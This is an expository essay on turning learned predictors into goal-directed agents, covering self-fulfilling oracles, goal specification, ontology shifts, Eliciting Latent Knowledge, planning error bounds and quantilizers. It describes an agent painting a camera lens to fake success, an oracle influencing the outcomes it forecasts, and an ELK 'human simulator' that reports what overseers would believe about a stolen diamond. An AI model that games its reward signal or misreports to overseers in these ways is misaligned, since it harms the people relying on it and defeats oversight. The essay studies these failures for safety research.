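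Both bank forecasts are stable, but the 99 per cent forecast has the lower expected error. If p is the true probability of failure, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for 5 per cent and 0.0099 for 99 per cent. A predictor selected for low error after publication would therefore do best by forecasting 99 per cent and starting the run, even though nobody gave it a preference about banks. A predictor that is instead trained only on past outcomes and refitted from time to time settles on whichever stable forecast is on its side of the threshold. If it starts at 20 per cent, it ends at 5, and if it starts at 40, it ends at 99.

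Self-defeating forecasts have the opposite problem. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge if the published chance of a jam is at least one half, and otherwise all use it and cause a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure. No forecast is stable, and refitting to the results keeps switching the forecast between a certain jam and no jam. The forecast with the lowest error is one half, even though drivers then avoid the bridge and no jam occurs.

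The sudden jump in the drivers' behaviour causes the trouble. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting settles on a single stable forecast if people's reactions are weak enough compared with the curvature of the error measure. When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, this means that moving the forecast by one point must move the average outcome by less than one point. They also show that stable and optimal forecasts are close together when reactions are weak.

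A stable forecast may still be bad to publish. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, in a certain technical sense, but shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. In medicine, accuracy may not even be the aim. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of estimating a patient's risk of a disease so that doctors can prevent it, where everyone hopes the estimate will turn out too high.

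### Unread answers and ranges

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. Each answer has a small chance of triggering an "erasure", in which an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone sees the answer. The oracle therefore maximises its reward by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and it gains nothing by influencing the reader. In the bank example, it would answer 5 per cent.

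The drawback is that the published answer may be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors read its forecasts. A company's profit after publication was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the network learns to forecast 6, and the company makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. During training, only the error on unread answers went to zero.

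The design also limits which questions users can ask. An automatic system must be able to check the answer after an erasure, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. After an erasure, users must go without an answer, even from a second oracle, because that oracle's answer would become part of the world the first one is predicting.

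Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer that assumes no one will read it describes the wrong situation, since anyone who asks a question intends to read the reply. He accepts that answers influence people and tries to remove the oracle's choice among the answers that would come true if given, by having it report a set of probabilities instead of one. Bengio treats each released prediction as an intervention and leaves that choice to audited rules in the surrounding code.

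If readers take any part of the set as their answer and act on it, the resulting probability must lie in the set, and the set may contain only probabilities that arise this way. Heitzig's oracle reports the smallest such set. A standard theorem about ordered collections guarantees that it exists, and a computer can build it up, starting with what would happen if the oracle refused to answer. The company above would make a profit of 6 without a forecast. If Heitzig also requires the set to be a range, and investors treat a range like its midpoint, the oracle's answer is the range from 6 to 10.5.

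Such answers can be awkward. In Heitzig's main example, three forecasts of a start-up's chance of success (0.1, 0.8 and 0.9) would come true if the oracle gave them, and the chance is 0.4 if it says nothing. The smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few isolated points above that, and leaves out both 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that must include all three forecasts gives 0.10 to 0.90, which tells the founder very little. For the bank, the smallest set is 5 per cent alone if depositors stay calm when the oracle declines to answer. If its silence would start a run, the answer is 99 per cent.

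With a set, the wrapper also needs a further rule, such as assuming the worst, because it can't average scores over a range of probabilities without one. And the oracle has to predict how people would react to every answer it might give, while the records only show how they reacted to the answers it gave. Heitzig lists this among the open questions. The heater log has the same problem with heater settings.

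## Stating the objective in terms the predictor can use

The wrapper has to compute each outcome's score, U(o), from the predictor's reports, so "any objective" means any objective that can be computed from them. A predictor may forecast the effects of every action correctly and still be useless if the wrapper can't compute from those forecasts how well each action serves the objective. Armstrong's version of the construction has a similar limit, since it covers only goals that someone can measure.

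Predictors report outcomes in three main forms, and each form suits different objectives:

| The predictor reports | The wrapper scores | Objectives it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings, such as tomorrow's camera picture | The readings | "Keep the thermometer above 10°C" | Facts that leave no trace in the readings, or that something else can imitate |
| Internal states, which are long lists of numbers that the predictor learned to use | Closeness to a target state | "Make the scene look like this photograph" | Facts that the numbers leave out, or that nobody can give an example of |
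| Probabilities that sentences are true | The sentences | "The seedlings are alive at eight and the heater used under 10 kWh" | Cases where the probability follows what people would believe instead of what is true |

Sensor readings are enough to state the objective if nobody cares about anything beyond the readings themselves. This is true for a program that plays on Lichess, because the position it receives is the game. It isn't true in a greenhouse, where people care about the plants and the camera picture is only evidence about them.

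### Painting the lens

Suppose the greenhouse now has a camera and a small robot arm, and the predictor forecasts the picture the camera will take at eight in the morning. The grower sets the objective "the camera shows green plants", and the wrapper counts a picture as a success if most of it is green. On a frosty night, as before, the crop has a 96 per cent chance of surviving with the heater on and the vent shut, and a 40 per cent chance with the heater off. A quarter of frost-killed crops still look green at eight. The arm can also paint the lens green, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it applies the paint too thickly and the picture comes out black.

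| Action | Camera shows green | Seedlings alive |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paint the lens | **0.99** | 0.40 |
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The wrapper paints the lens, which does nothing for the plants. Every number in the table is correct, so a more accurate predictor wouldn't help. A less accurate predictor that didn't account for the paint's effect on the camera would have saved the crop.

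The grower could install more cameras. If each coat of paint fails independently, painting two lenses succeeds with probability 0.980 and painting three with probability 0.9703, which is still slightly better than heating. With four cameras, heating is more likely to succeed, unless the arm can also reach the cable and send all four the picture from last Tuesday. A program that recognises leaves would reject a green blur, but it would accept a photograph of healthy seedlings taped over the lens. The grower could also delete painting from the list of actions. That works if the list is short enough for her to read through, but not if the actions are long sequences of motor commands.

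De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, objects to goals of this kind for the same reason. A reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the builders want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. He wants the goal to refer to the world itself, which requires a predictor that describes the world in the terms used to state the goal.

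### Goals given as images

One way to avoid writing the goal by hand is to show the system a picture of it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta system that controls a robot arm this way. They first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to fill in missing parts of a scene, using internal states instead of pixels. They then trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video to predict how a given arm movement changes the internal state. The robot videos included failures, and the training used no rewards or task labels.

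To set a goal, a person supplies a photograph of the finished task. The system converts the photograph and the current camera picture into internal states, and looks for a sequence of movements that minimises

```
distance(movements)  =  ‖ predicted state after movements  −  goal state ‖₁
```

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again. This is the wrapper's loop with U equal to minus the distance. The network predicts a single state instead of giving probabilities, so the wrapper has nothing to average.

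Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations that can also take a goal image.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
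| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The arm placed the box more often than it grasped it in the grasping test, even though placing a box requires grasping it first, so the tests probably differed in more than length. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The program aimed at the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal photograph for four, so the person setting the goal also supplied an outline of the plan.

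*RoboJEPA* (2026), a later system of the same type, plans further ahead and needs only the final image. To make that image, the experimenters first had to produce the outcome themselves by running the robot through a preset motion and putting the object into its grip by hand.

A photograph is a poor way to express many ordinary goals. A picture of a cup on a shelf also specifies the position of the box and the lighting, because the distance counts everything that the internal state records. "Put the cup anywhere on the shelf" would need a picture for each position. The distance depends only on the final state, so adding "without spilling" or "and leave it there until Friday" has no effect on the score. "Use as little electricity as possible" has no finished state to photograph. A picture also cannot show that the inside of an opaque flask is clean.

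The goal image is also a sensor reading, so the lens problem remains. An arm that could hold the goal photograph in front of the camera would bring the distance between the camera image and the goal image close to zero. This was unlikely with these arms because the search covered only small gripper movements.

An objective written directly on the internal states would need no photographs, but somebody would have to know what the numbers in those states mean. V-JEPA 2 turns each picture into 360,448 numbers, none of them labelled with what it represents. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists this opacity as a drawback of the approach. The states may also lack information the objective needs. Assran and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, but a grower may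 care about one particular leaf. Liu, Huang and colleagues point out in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) that learning to predict internal states doesn't by itself make those states keep the information needed for control. They added training that ties the states to the robot's actions and to physical positions and motion, and reached success rates of 87 to 100 per cent on three of four benchmark tasks.

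How a predictor organises its states can greatly affect success, even when the goals stay the same. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects. It reports 86.1 per cent success on its own robot-arm test with image goals, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model.

Several 2026 systems replace the photograph of the goal with words. *Grounded World Model* (2026) predicts the internal states of a model that already relates video to language, so it can compare a predicted future with a written instruction. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains the predictor itself to turn an instruction into a series of target states. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) uses a small extra network to turn sentences into targets. Its planner succeeded about a quarter of the time on both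 the medium and hard versions of a pushing task when given a sentence for each stage, compared with 27 and 16 per cent when given a real picture of the goal. Using words instead of a picture therefore did little harm on this task, although the planner failed most of the time with either kind of goal.

### When the predictor's terms change

An engineer can replace the predictor and keep the same objective only if the new predictor describes outcomes in the same terms. A predictor's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. An agent has what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis when it adopts a better ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. In his example, an agent aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer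 apply that definition.

His proposal is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and apply the old scores there:

```
U_new(s)  =  Σ_r  φ(r | s) · U_old(r)
```

Here s is a state in the new model, r is a state in the old one, and φ(r | s) is the probability that s translates to r. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model be used in place of the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as using the new model directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

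De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends with the ends, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle position about equally between the old second and third. Under this translation, the right-hand end of the longer corridor scores 1 and every other position scores 0, as most people would expect.

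The same translation gives a more doubtful result for a different goal. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four positions. In the new corridor, the fourth position scores 1 and the third only about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is right if, say, the grower wanted it next to the end wall, but wrong if she wanted it three places from the door. The method can't determine which she meant because it uses only the structure of the two models. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says that it applies only to a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

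Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser shows how hard the problem is even with unlimited computing power. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the task as writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal can be stated as maximising the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but it is hard to apply to AIXI's hypotheses, which are arbitrary programs that only have to produce the right sensor readings. Even if one of them contains a model of every atom in the world, there is no general rule for finding the atoms in it.

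Suppose the designer allows only hypotheses about universes of classical atoms, in which the program always represents carbon as an object of type 6. The agent can now count diamonds. But the real universe isn't made of classical atoms, and the agent will find evidence of quantum physics. The simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what the agent would do in our universe.

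A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and keep pursuing the same goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says there is no candidate formula for it, though de Blanc's translation is arguably one for very small models. Any formula would also have to settle borderline cases. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the definition of diamond doesn't specify whether it counts. For the grower, the borderline case might be a seedling with dead leaves and living roots. Arbital expects such problems well before an AI discovers new physics, because a system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time.

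In these examples, one agent's terms change, but Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes the same difficulty between a person and a machine. People infer most of what they value instead of sensing it directly. For example, they infer whether a stranger is happy, and they want the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. In statistics, such things are called *latent variables* in a person's model of the world. The machine has a different model, which may contain nothing that corresponds to them. If someone wants the ghosts in her house to be content, and the machine's model has no ghosts, it's unclear what the machine should do for her.

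The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the machine's model, if any, correspond to those in the person's, and what "correspond" means. The machine may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but the objective may be undefined if it uses its own. Wentworth adds that asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't help, since they can rank only what they notice. A machine trained on such rankings might infer that people want mass killings kept out of the news. One reader replied that no general matching procedure could settle cases like the ghosts, because the right answer depends on how the person would want the machine to handle them.

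### The diamond in the vault

Wentworth's problem would matter less if the wrapper could ask the predictor, in words, whether an action will achieve the goal. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine how to train a system to answer truthfully. Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the video so far from a camera in the vault and a sequence of actions, and forecasts the video that will follow. People judge whether the forecast videos look good, a model learns to predict their judgements, and a search program picks the actions with the best predicted judgement.

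Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the forecast video would look perfect. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have computed internally that the machinery would make the swap. This is the *latent knowledge* in the title.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which finds the predictor's internal representation of the diamond and puts it into words. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions and gives that answer.

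| What happens | A person watching concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gives up at the locked door | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The machinery swaps in a perfect fake | Still there | **Gone** | Still there |

The reporters give identical answers on cases like the first two rows, so training on those cases does not favor either one. They would give different answers on the last row, but the people who write the training labels would get that case wrong. If they included it, they would label it "still there", and the human simulator would score better than the direct translator.

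The obvious remedy is to find labellers who know more. For example, someone could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the results herself. The direct translator would then score better than a reporter that copies the observers. But it would not score better than one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts, because that reporter could think of every trick the operator might try. AI assistants could teach people new science so that they recognise more tricks, but the predictor may still learn regularities with less computation than any process that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model contains nothing recognisable as a diamond, so people would again have to translate between ontologies.

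"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers favouring the honest reporter, the direct translator, over the human simulator by penalising features of their internal workings. A penalty for complexity helps only up to a point. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model is fixed, while the translator grows as the predictor becomes larger and more unlike human thinking. At some point the translator becomes the more complex of the two. Penalties for computing time are more promising, since the translator can reuse the predictor's work, but the paper describes ways they could fail too.

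The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the problem, describe a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by basing its answers on some other hidden difference between the two worlds, such as the temperature of a wire, instead of on whether the diamond is safe.

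None of this shows that real training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable the predictor becomes. They accept that large language models may mostly use human concepts, in which case translation could be fairly easy. They also couldn't say whether matching the two ontologies made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

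### Understanding the goal and reporting on it

Users of current language models may wonder why the goal needs so much work, since a model will answer "no" when asked whether painting the lens would save the seedlings. One reader of Wentworth's post argued more generally that an advanced AI will probably know very well what people mean by their words, and even what they would mean if their ideas were clearer.

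This reply answers a good part of the problem. If the predictor can give a probability for the sentence "there is more diamond than before", nobody has to define diamond by object types. An objective stated in words is also easier to reuse with a new predictor than a formula written for one model's internal states, and a language model can apply the words to borderline cases about as people would. For example, a seedling with dead leaves and living roots needs no special rule if the system can judge that most growers would wait a week before throwing it out.

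But the human simulator in the vault understands the question too. It has to know exactly what people mean by "diamond" and "still there" to predict what they will conclude. It then reports that conclusion whether or not the diamond is there, so understanding the question doesn't guarantee a true answer.

The wrapper needs the probability that the seedlings will be alive if it takes an action. A model that has learned to predict text may instead give something closer to the probability that a person describing the situation would write that the seedlings are alive. The two probabilities agree when the writer knows the facts. Further training on people's approval doesn't necessarily make the model give the first instead of the second. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that if the trainers never make mistakes, training doesn't favor an AI that tells the truth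 over one that tells them what they think is true. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) offers a partial solution by marking verified facts differently from people's claims in the training data.

Understanding is easier to test than truthful reporting. An examiner can describe a situation in full, including the paint on the lens, and compare the model's verdict with people's. Testing truthful reporting requires cases in which the examiner knows something the model would expect people to miss. A grower can do this by recording the system's answer, then counting the live seedlings in the greenhouse in the morning. If she trains the system on her counts, it will learn to predict what she finds there, which is much better evidence about the plants than a camera picture. It could still mislead her about anything she wouldn't notice while counting, such as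 a root disease that shows only after she has sold the plants.

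## How prediction errors limit the wrapped agent

Every learned predictor gets some probabilities wrong, so the agent can choose badly even if the grower has settled on an objective and the wrapper scores every outcome correctly. A small error can have no effect or ruin a plan, depending largely on how many steps the plan has and how many plans the wrapper compares.

### Errors that build up over a plan

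The *total variation distance* between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the predictor gives frost a 70 per cent chance and the true chance is 71 per cent, the distance is 0.01.

Assume that the predictor's forecast of the next step is always within distance e of the truth, whatever the situation and the action. The wrapper follows a policy for H steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. To see how wrong the policy's predicted total can be, imagine running it once in the real greenhouse and once inside the model. Both runs start in the same situation. After one step, the probabilities of the possible situations differ by at most e, after two steps by at most 2e, and so on, because each step adds at most e to the gap. No reward is above 1, so the expected rewards at any step differ by no more than the gap at that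 step. Adding up the steps gives

```
| predicted total − real total |  ≤  0 + e + 2e + ... + (H−1)e  =  e·H·(H−1)/2
```

The wrapper chooses the policy with the highest predicted total. At worst, the model underrates the best policy by this amount and overrates the chosen one by the same amount, so

```
loss from planning on the model  ≤  e·H·(H−1)
```

This is a simple form of the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that such sums are too pessimistic for long plans, because they keep adding e even when the two runs have nothing left in common. They follow the overlap between the runs instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of it, which limits the error in the predicted total to H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e. They prove that no smaller limit always holds.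 Doubling it for planning, with e = 0.001, gives the last column:

| Steps | Highest possible total | Simple limit on the loss | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 735 |

At 1,000 steps the simple limit is uninformative, because the loss can't be much more than the highest possible total. The tighter limit still allows a large loss. Suppose the agent earns a point for every hour a plant is alive, and the plant would never die if left alone. The model gives it a 0.001 chance of dying each hour, so it predicts 632 points over 1,000 hours for leaving the plant alone, when the true total is 1,000. The model can also overrate a rival plan by 368 points, so a plan it values at 633 may really earn 265. The wrapper then picks the rival plan and loses about 735 points, although no hourly forecast was off by more than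 0.001.

The simple limit for the greenhouse's 72 ten-minute steps is 5.1 points out of 72. Rechecking the thermometer doesn't lower this limit, because the lemma already assumes a policy that reacts to each new situation.

The number e depends only on the predictor, so the same limit applies to every objective with rewards in this range. An engineer who has established e once can therefore change the objective without testing the predictor again.

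The actual loss may also be zero. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a wrapper whose estimate of every plan's value is within some margin of the truth. If the best plan is better than the second-best by more than twice that margin, the wrapper picks it. At dusk in the greenhouse, heating gave a survival probability of 1.00 and doing nothing gave 0.60, so an error of 0.19 in each figure wouldn't change the choice.

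The same paper covers objectives that score only the final outcome, from 0 to 1. For these, the loss is at most twice the sum of H·e and the error in scoring outcomes. Over 72 steps, prediction error accounts for 0.14 of that limit. A better world model reduces that part but not scoring errors, such as mistaking green paint for green plants.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better guarantees must come from training models differently, because more careful analysis of the errors can do little more to improve them.

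### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The simulation lemma limits the loss from prediction errors, but choosing the plan with the highest estimate pushes the loss towards that limit. A plan can get the highest estimate because it is good or because the predictor overestimates its value.

Suppose every plan has a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The middle column below shows the average estimate for the plan that looks best. For the last column, one plan instead has a true value of 3, and its estimate has the same kind of error.

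| Plans compared | Apparent worth of the best-looking plan | Chance of choosing the plan worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.5% |

A longer search makes this wrapper worse, because each added plan is worthless but the predictor might wrongly rate it as excellent. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the *optimiser's curse*.

Search still helps if the plans' true values differ enough. If true values vary as much as the errors do, half of a plan's estimated advantage is real on average. The plan with the highest estimate out of a million then has a true value about 3.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.1 for the highest out of ten. The wrapper could halve every estimate to correct its expectations, but it would still choose the same plan.

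The curse does the most harm when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Predictors tend to be least reliable about unusual plans, and most of the greenhouse's 10³⁴ possible sequences of settings are unusual. A long search will therefore find many plans that look excellent only because nothing in the training data resembles them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder choice rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes an agent that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Such an agent can do harm even if its predictions are perfect, because its objective leaves something out.

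A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that some trusted, unambitious decision-maker would take each action. In the greenhouse, this could be a hired hand with ordinary habits. A 1 per cent quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up 1 per cent of the hand's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the hand would be to take it. For a fraction q, this guarantees

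```
P(action | quantilizer)    ≤  (1/q) · P(action | base)
expected harm, quantilizer  ≤  (1/q) · expected harm, base
```

The second line follows from the first for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms nobody thought to include in the objective. If the hired hand would paint the camera lens on one night in 100,000, a 1 per cent quantilizer paints it on at most one night in 1,000, while a wrapper that maximises the greenness of the picture paints it every frosty night.

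When the estimates are good, a quantilizer scores lower than a maximiser. With true values and errors that vary equally, as above, a plan from the top 1 per cent has a true value of about 1.9 on average, compared with 3.4 for the best-looking of a million. A smaller q narrows the difference but weakens the guarantee. With q at one in a million, the rule allows a millionfold increase in harm and behaves almost like a maximiser. A quantilizer also can't use a plan that the hired hand would never think of, however good it is.

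The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. If the hand starts a fire once in 50 nights, a limit of 100 times his expected harm gives no protection. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A quantilizer that makes each of the night's 72 choices separately could raise the probability of a particular sequence by a factor of 100 with each choice, or 10¹⁴⁴ in total. To keep the factor at 100, it has to rank and draw policies for the whole night.

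The rule also tolerates prediction errors that would mislead a maximiser. Here the harm is the amount by which the predictor overrates a plan. If the predictor overrates the hand's plans by 0.0005 on average, it overrates the quantilizer's choice by at most 0.05 on average. An engineer can estimate the average error from records of what the hand did. That average doesn't limit the error in a maximiser's choice, because a maximiser may pick the plan with the largest error.

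### Accuracy where the objective leads

*Coverage* is the extent to which the training data include the situations a policy will encounter and the actions it will take. Suppose the predictor learns from records of 10,000 frosty nights, and the grower turned the heater off and opened the vent on only ten of them. The true chance of survival with those settings is 5 per cent, but the predictor predicts 55 per cent. Its predictions for all the other nights are correct. Its average error over the records is therefore 0.0005, so it would pass almost any test on past data.

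A wrapper that tries to save the crop still heats the greenhouse with the vent shut, so the error doesn't change its choice. But the error misleads the wrapper of the grower with whitefly, who wants the crop dead. For an unheated greenhouse, it compares a predicted 55 per cent chance of survival with the vent open to the correct 40 per cent with the vent shut, and shuts the vent. The crop then has a 60 per cent chance of dying, when opening the vent would have made it 95 per cent.

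Two versions of the simulation lemma describe how prediction errors limit the agent. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) counts the model's errors only in situations that the policy would reach according to the model, and a new objective changes those situations. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error bound with one term for the model's error on the recorded data and another for the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. More records of the same behaviour reduce only the first term. The survey adds that some methods have the model predict fewer than about ten steps ahead at a time because errors compound.

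### Collecting enough data for every reward

It is possible to calculate how much exploration would be enough for all objectives at once. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that first explores without any reward and must later plan for whatever reward function someone gives it, without collecting more data. Their algorithm has four steps:

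1. For each state and time, invent a reward for being in that state at that time, and use an existing learning method to find policies that get there.
2. Run these policies at random and record what happens.
3. Count how often each action led from one state to another, and use the frequencies as a model.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan on the model.

"Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning" proves a bound for environments with S states, A actions and runs of H steps. After a number of exploratory runs proportional to H⁵·S²·A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks, the policy planned for any reward function will, with high probability, fall short of the best by at most ε. This holds for any number of reward functions at once, even if an opponent chooses them after studying the earlier results.

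Some states may be so hard to reach that no practical amount of exploration would give good estimates there. The planner can ignore them, since a state that no policy reaches often can't add much to any policy's total reward. This requirement is weaker than the simulation lemma's, because the model can be badly wrong in such states.

Jin and colleagues prove that in the hardest environments, any method that covers every reward needs a number of runs proportional to at least S²·A·H²/ε². Learning for one reward known in advance takes about S times fewer runs. For a greenhouse with 20 states (S), four settings (A), 12 hourly steps (H) and an allowed shortfall of a quarter of a point (ε), the larger formula gives about 3.7 million nights, ignoring its unknown constant factor. A grower could run that many nights only in a simulator.

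The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can observe them completely. The transition probabilities must be the same in every run, and each run must start afresh from the same distribution. The agent must also be free to try any action. The grower would therefore have to let the agent freeze and roast seedlings to find out what happens, and nobody could collect data about stock market crashes this way.

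Later work does not require a finite list of states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) treats environments in which transitions and rewards depend linearly on a known list of features. In these environments, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that preparing for every reward that is linear in the features is no harder than learning for a single known one.

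### Taking a new reward without retraining

*Behavioural foundation models* are neural networks that prepare for many rewards in advance. During training, such a model learns a list of features φ that describe each state, and a family of policies, each with its own list of weights z. It also learns ψ, the amount of each feature that a policy will collect in future, with later steps counting for less. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of the future amounts:

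```
reward(s)  ≈  φ(s) · z
value of action a in state s  =  ψ(s, a, z) · z
```

ψ contains the prediction and z the objective, much as P and U do in the wrapper's formula. To use a new reward, an engineer scores a sample of states, finds the weights that best fit the scores, and runs the policy for those weights, with no further training or planning.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Motivo, a model of this kind that controls a simulated human body. It learned from 30 million steps of interaction, with training that favoured movements like those in about 29 hours of motion capture recordings. The paper tests it on 45 rewards for activities such as walking at a given speed, raising an arm or jumping. Each episode lasts 300 steps and scores at most 300 points.

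| Method | Average score | What a new reward requires |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard learning algorithm | 249.7 | A new training run |
| Planning with the true simulator | 178.5 | At least 30 minutes per episode |
| Meta Motivo | 151.7 | About 12 seconds |
| Diffuser, which plans with a learned model | 85.3 | About 5 hours per episode |

Meta Motivo reached 61 per cent of the score from separate training with TD3. The comparison slightly favours TD3, because TD3's figure is the best of five training runs and Meta Motivo's is the average of five. A larger version of Meta Motivo, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, reached 72 per cent. When the objective was to reach one of 50 poses, the smaller model succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for separate training.

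The planner that scored 178.5 with the true simulator did so badly with a learned model that Tirinzoni and colleagues left the results out of their main table. Prediction errors that compound over the plan would explain this, although the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Even with perfect predictions, the planner scored lower than TD3 because it could search only a fraction of the possible movements.

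Coverage limits Meta Motivo as well. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it struggles with movements far from the recordings, such as those on the ground. It also can't handle objects or find its way around a room, because it senses only its own body. But the recordings help too. Fifty people compared clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 on the reward tasks, and found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of cases, with about the same rate of success. A reward for moving forwards leaves out most of what people expect of walking, and the recordings supply some of it. They play a similar role to a quantilizer's base distribution.

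*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi et al., 2026) states that these methods find nearly optimal policies only for rewards that the learned features can express, so "any reward" is narrower than it might seem. Suppose temperature is the only feature, and the grower rewards anything between 18 and 22 degrees. A weight on temperature can only score warmer states higher or lower, so it can't express a preferred range. If most of the sampled states are cold, the best fit scores warmer states higher, and the policy overheats the greenhouse.

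Jajoo and colleagues found that training the features simply to predict the next state made the features of different states more alike, which reduces the range of rewards they can express. Adding a penalty for this similarity made the method competitive with more complicated ones. It also worked on data with low coverage, where earlier methods did poorly.

A policy may be poor even when the features can represent the reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the usual fit minimises the average error over all sampled states, so it can be inaccurate for the high-reward states that matter most. Tirinzoni and colleagues had already improved results by giving those states more weight.

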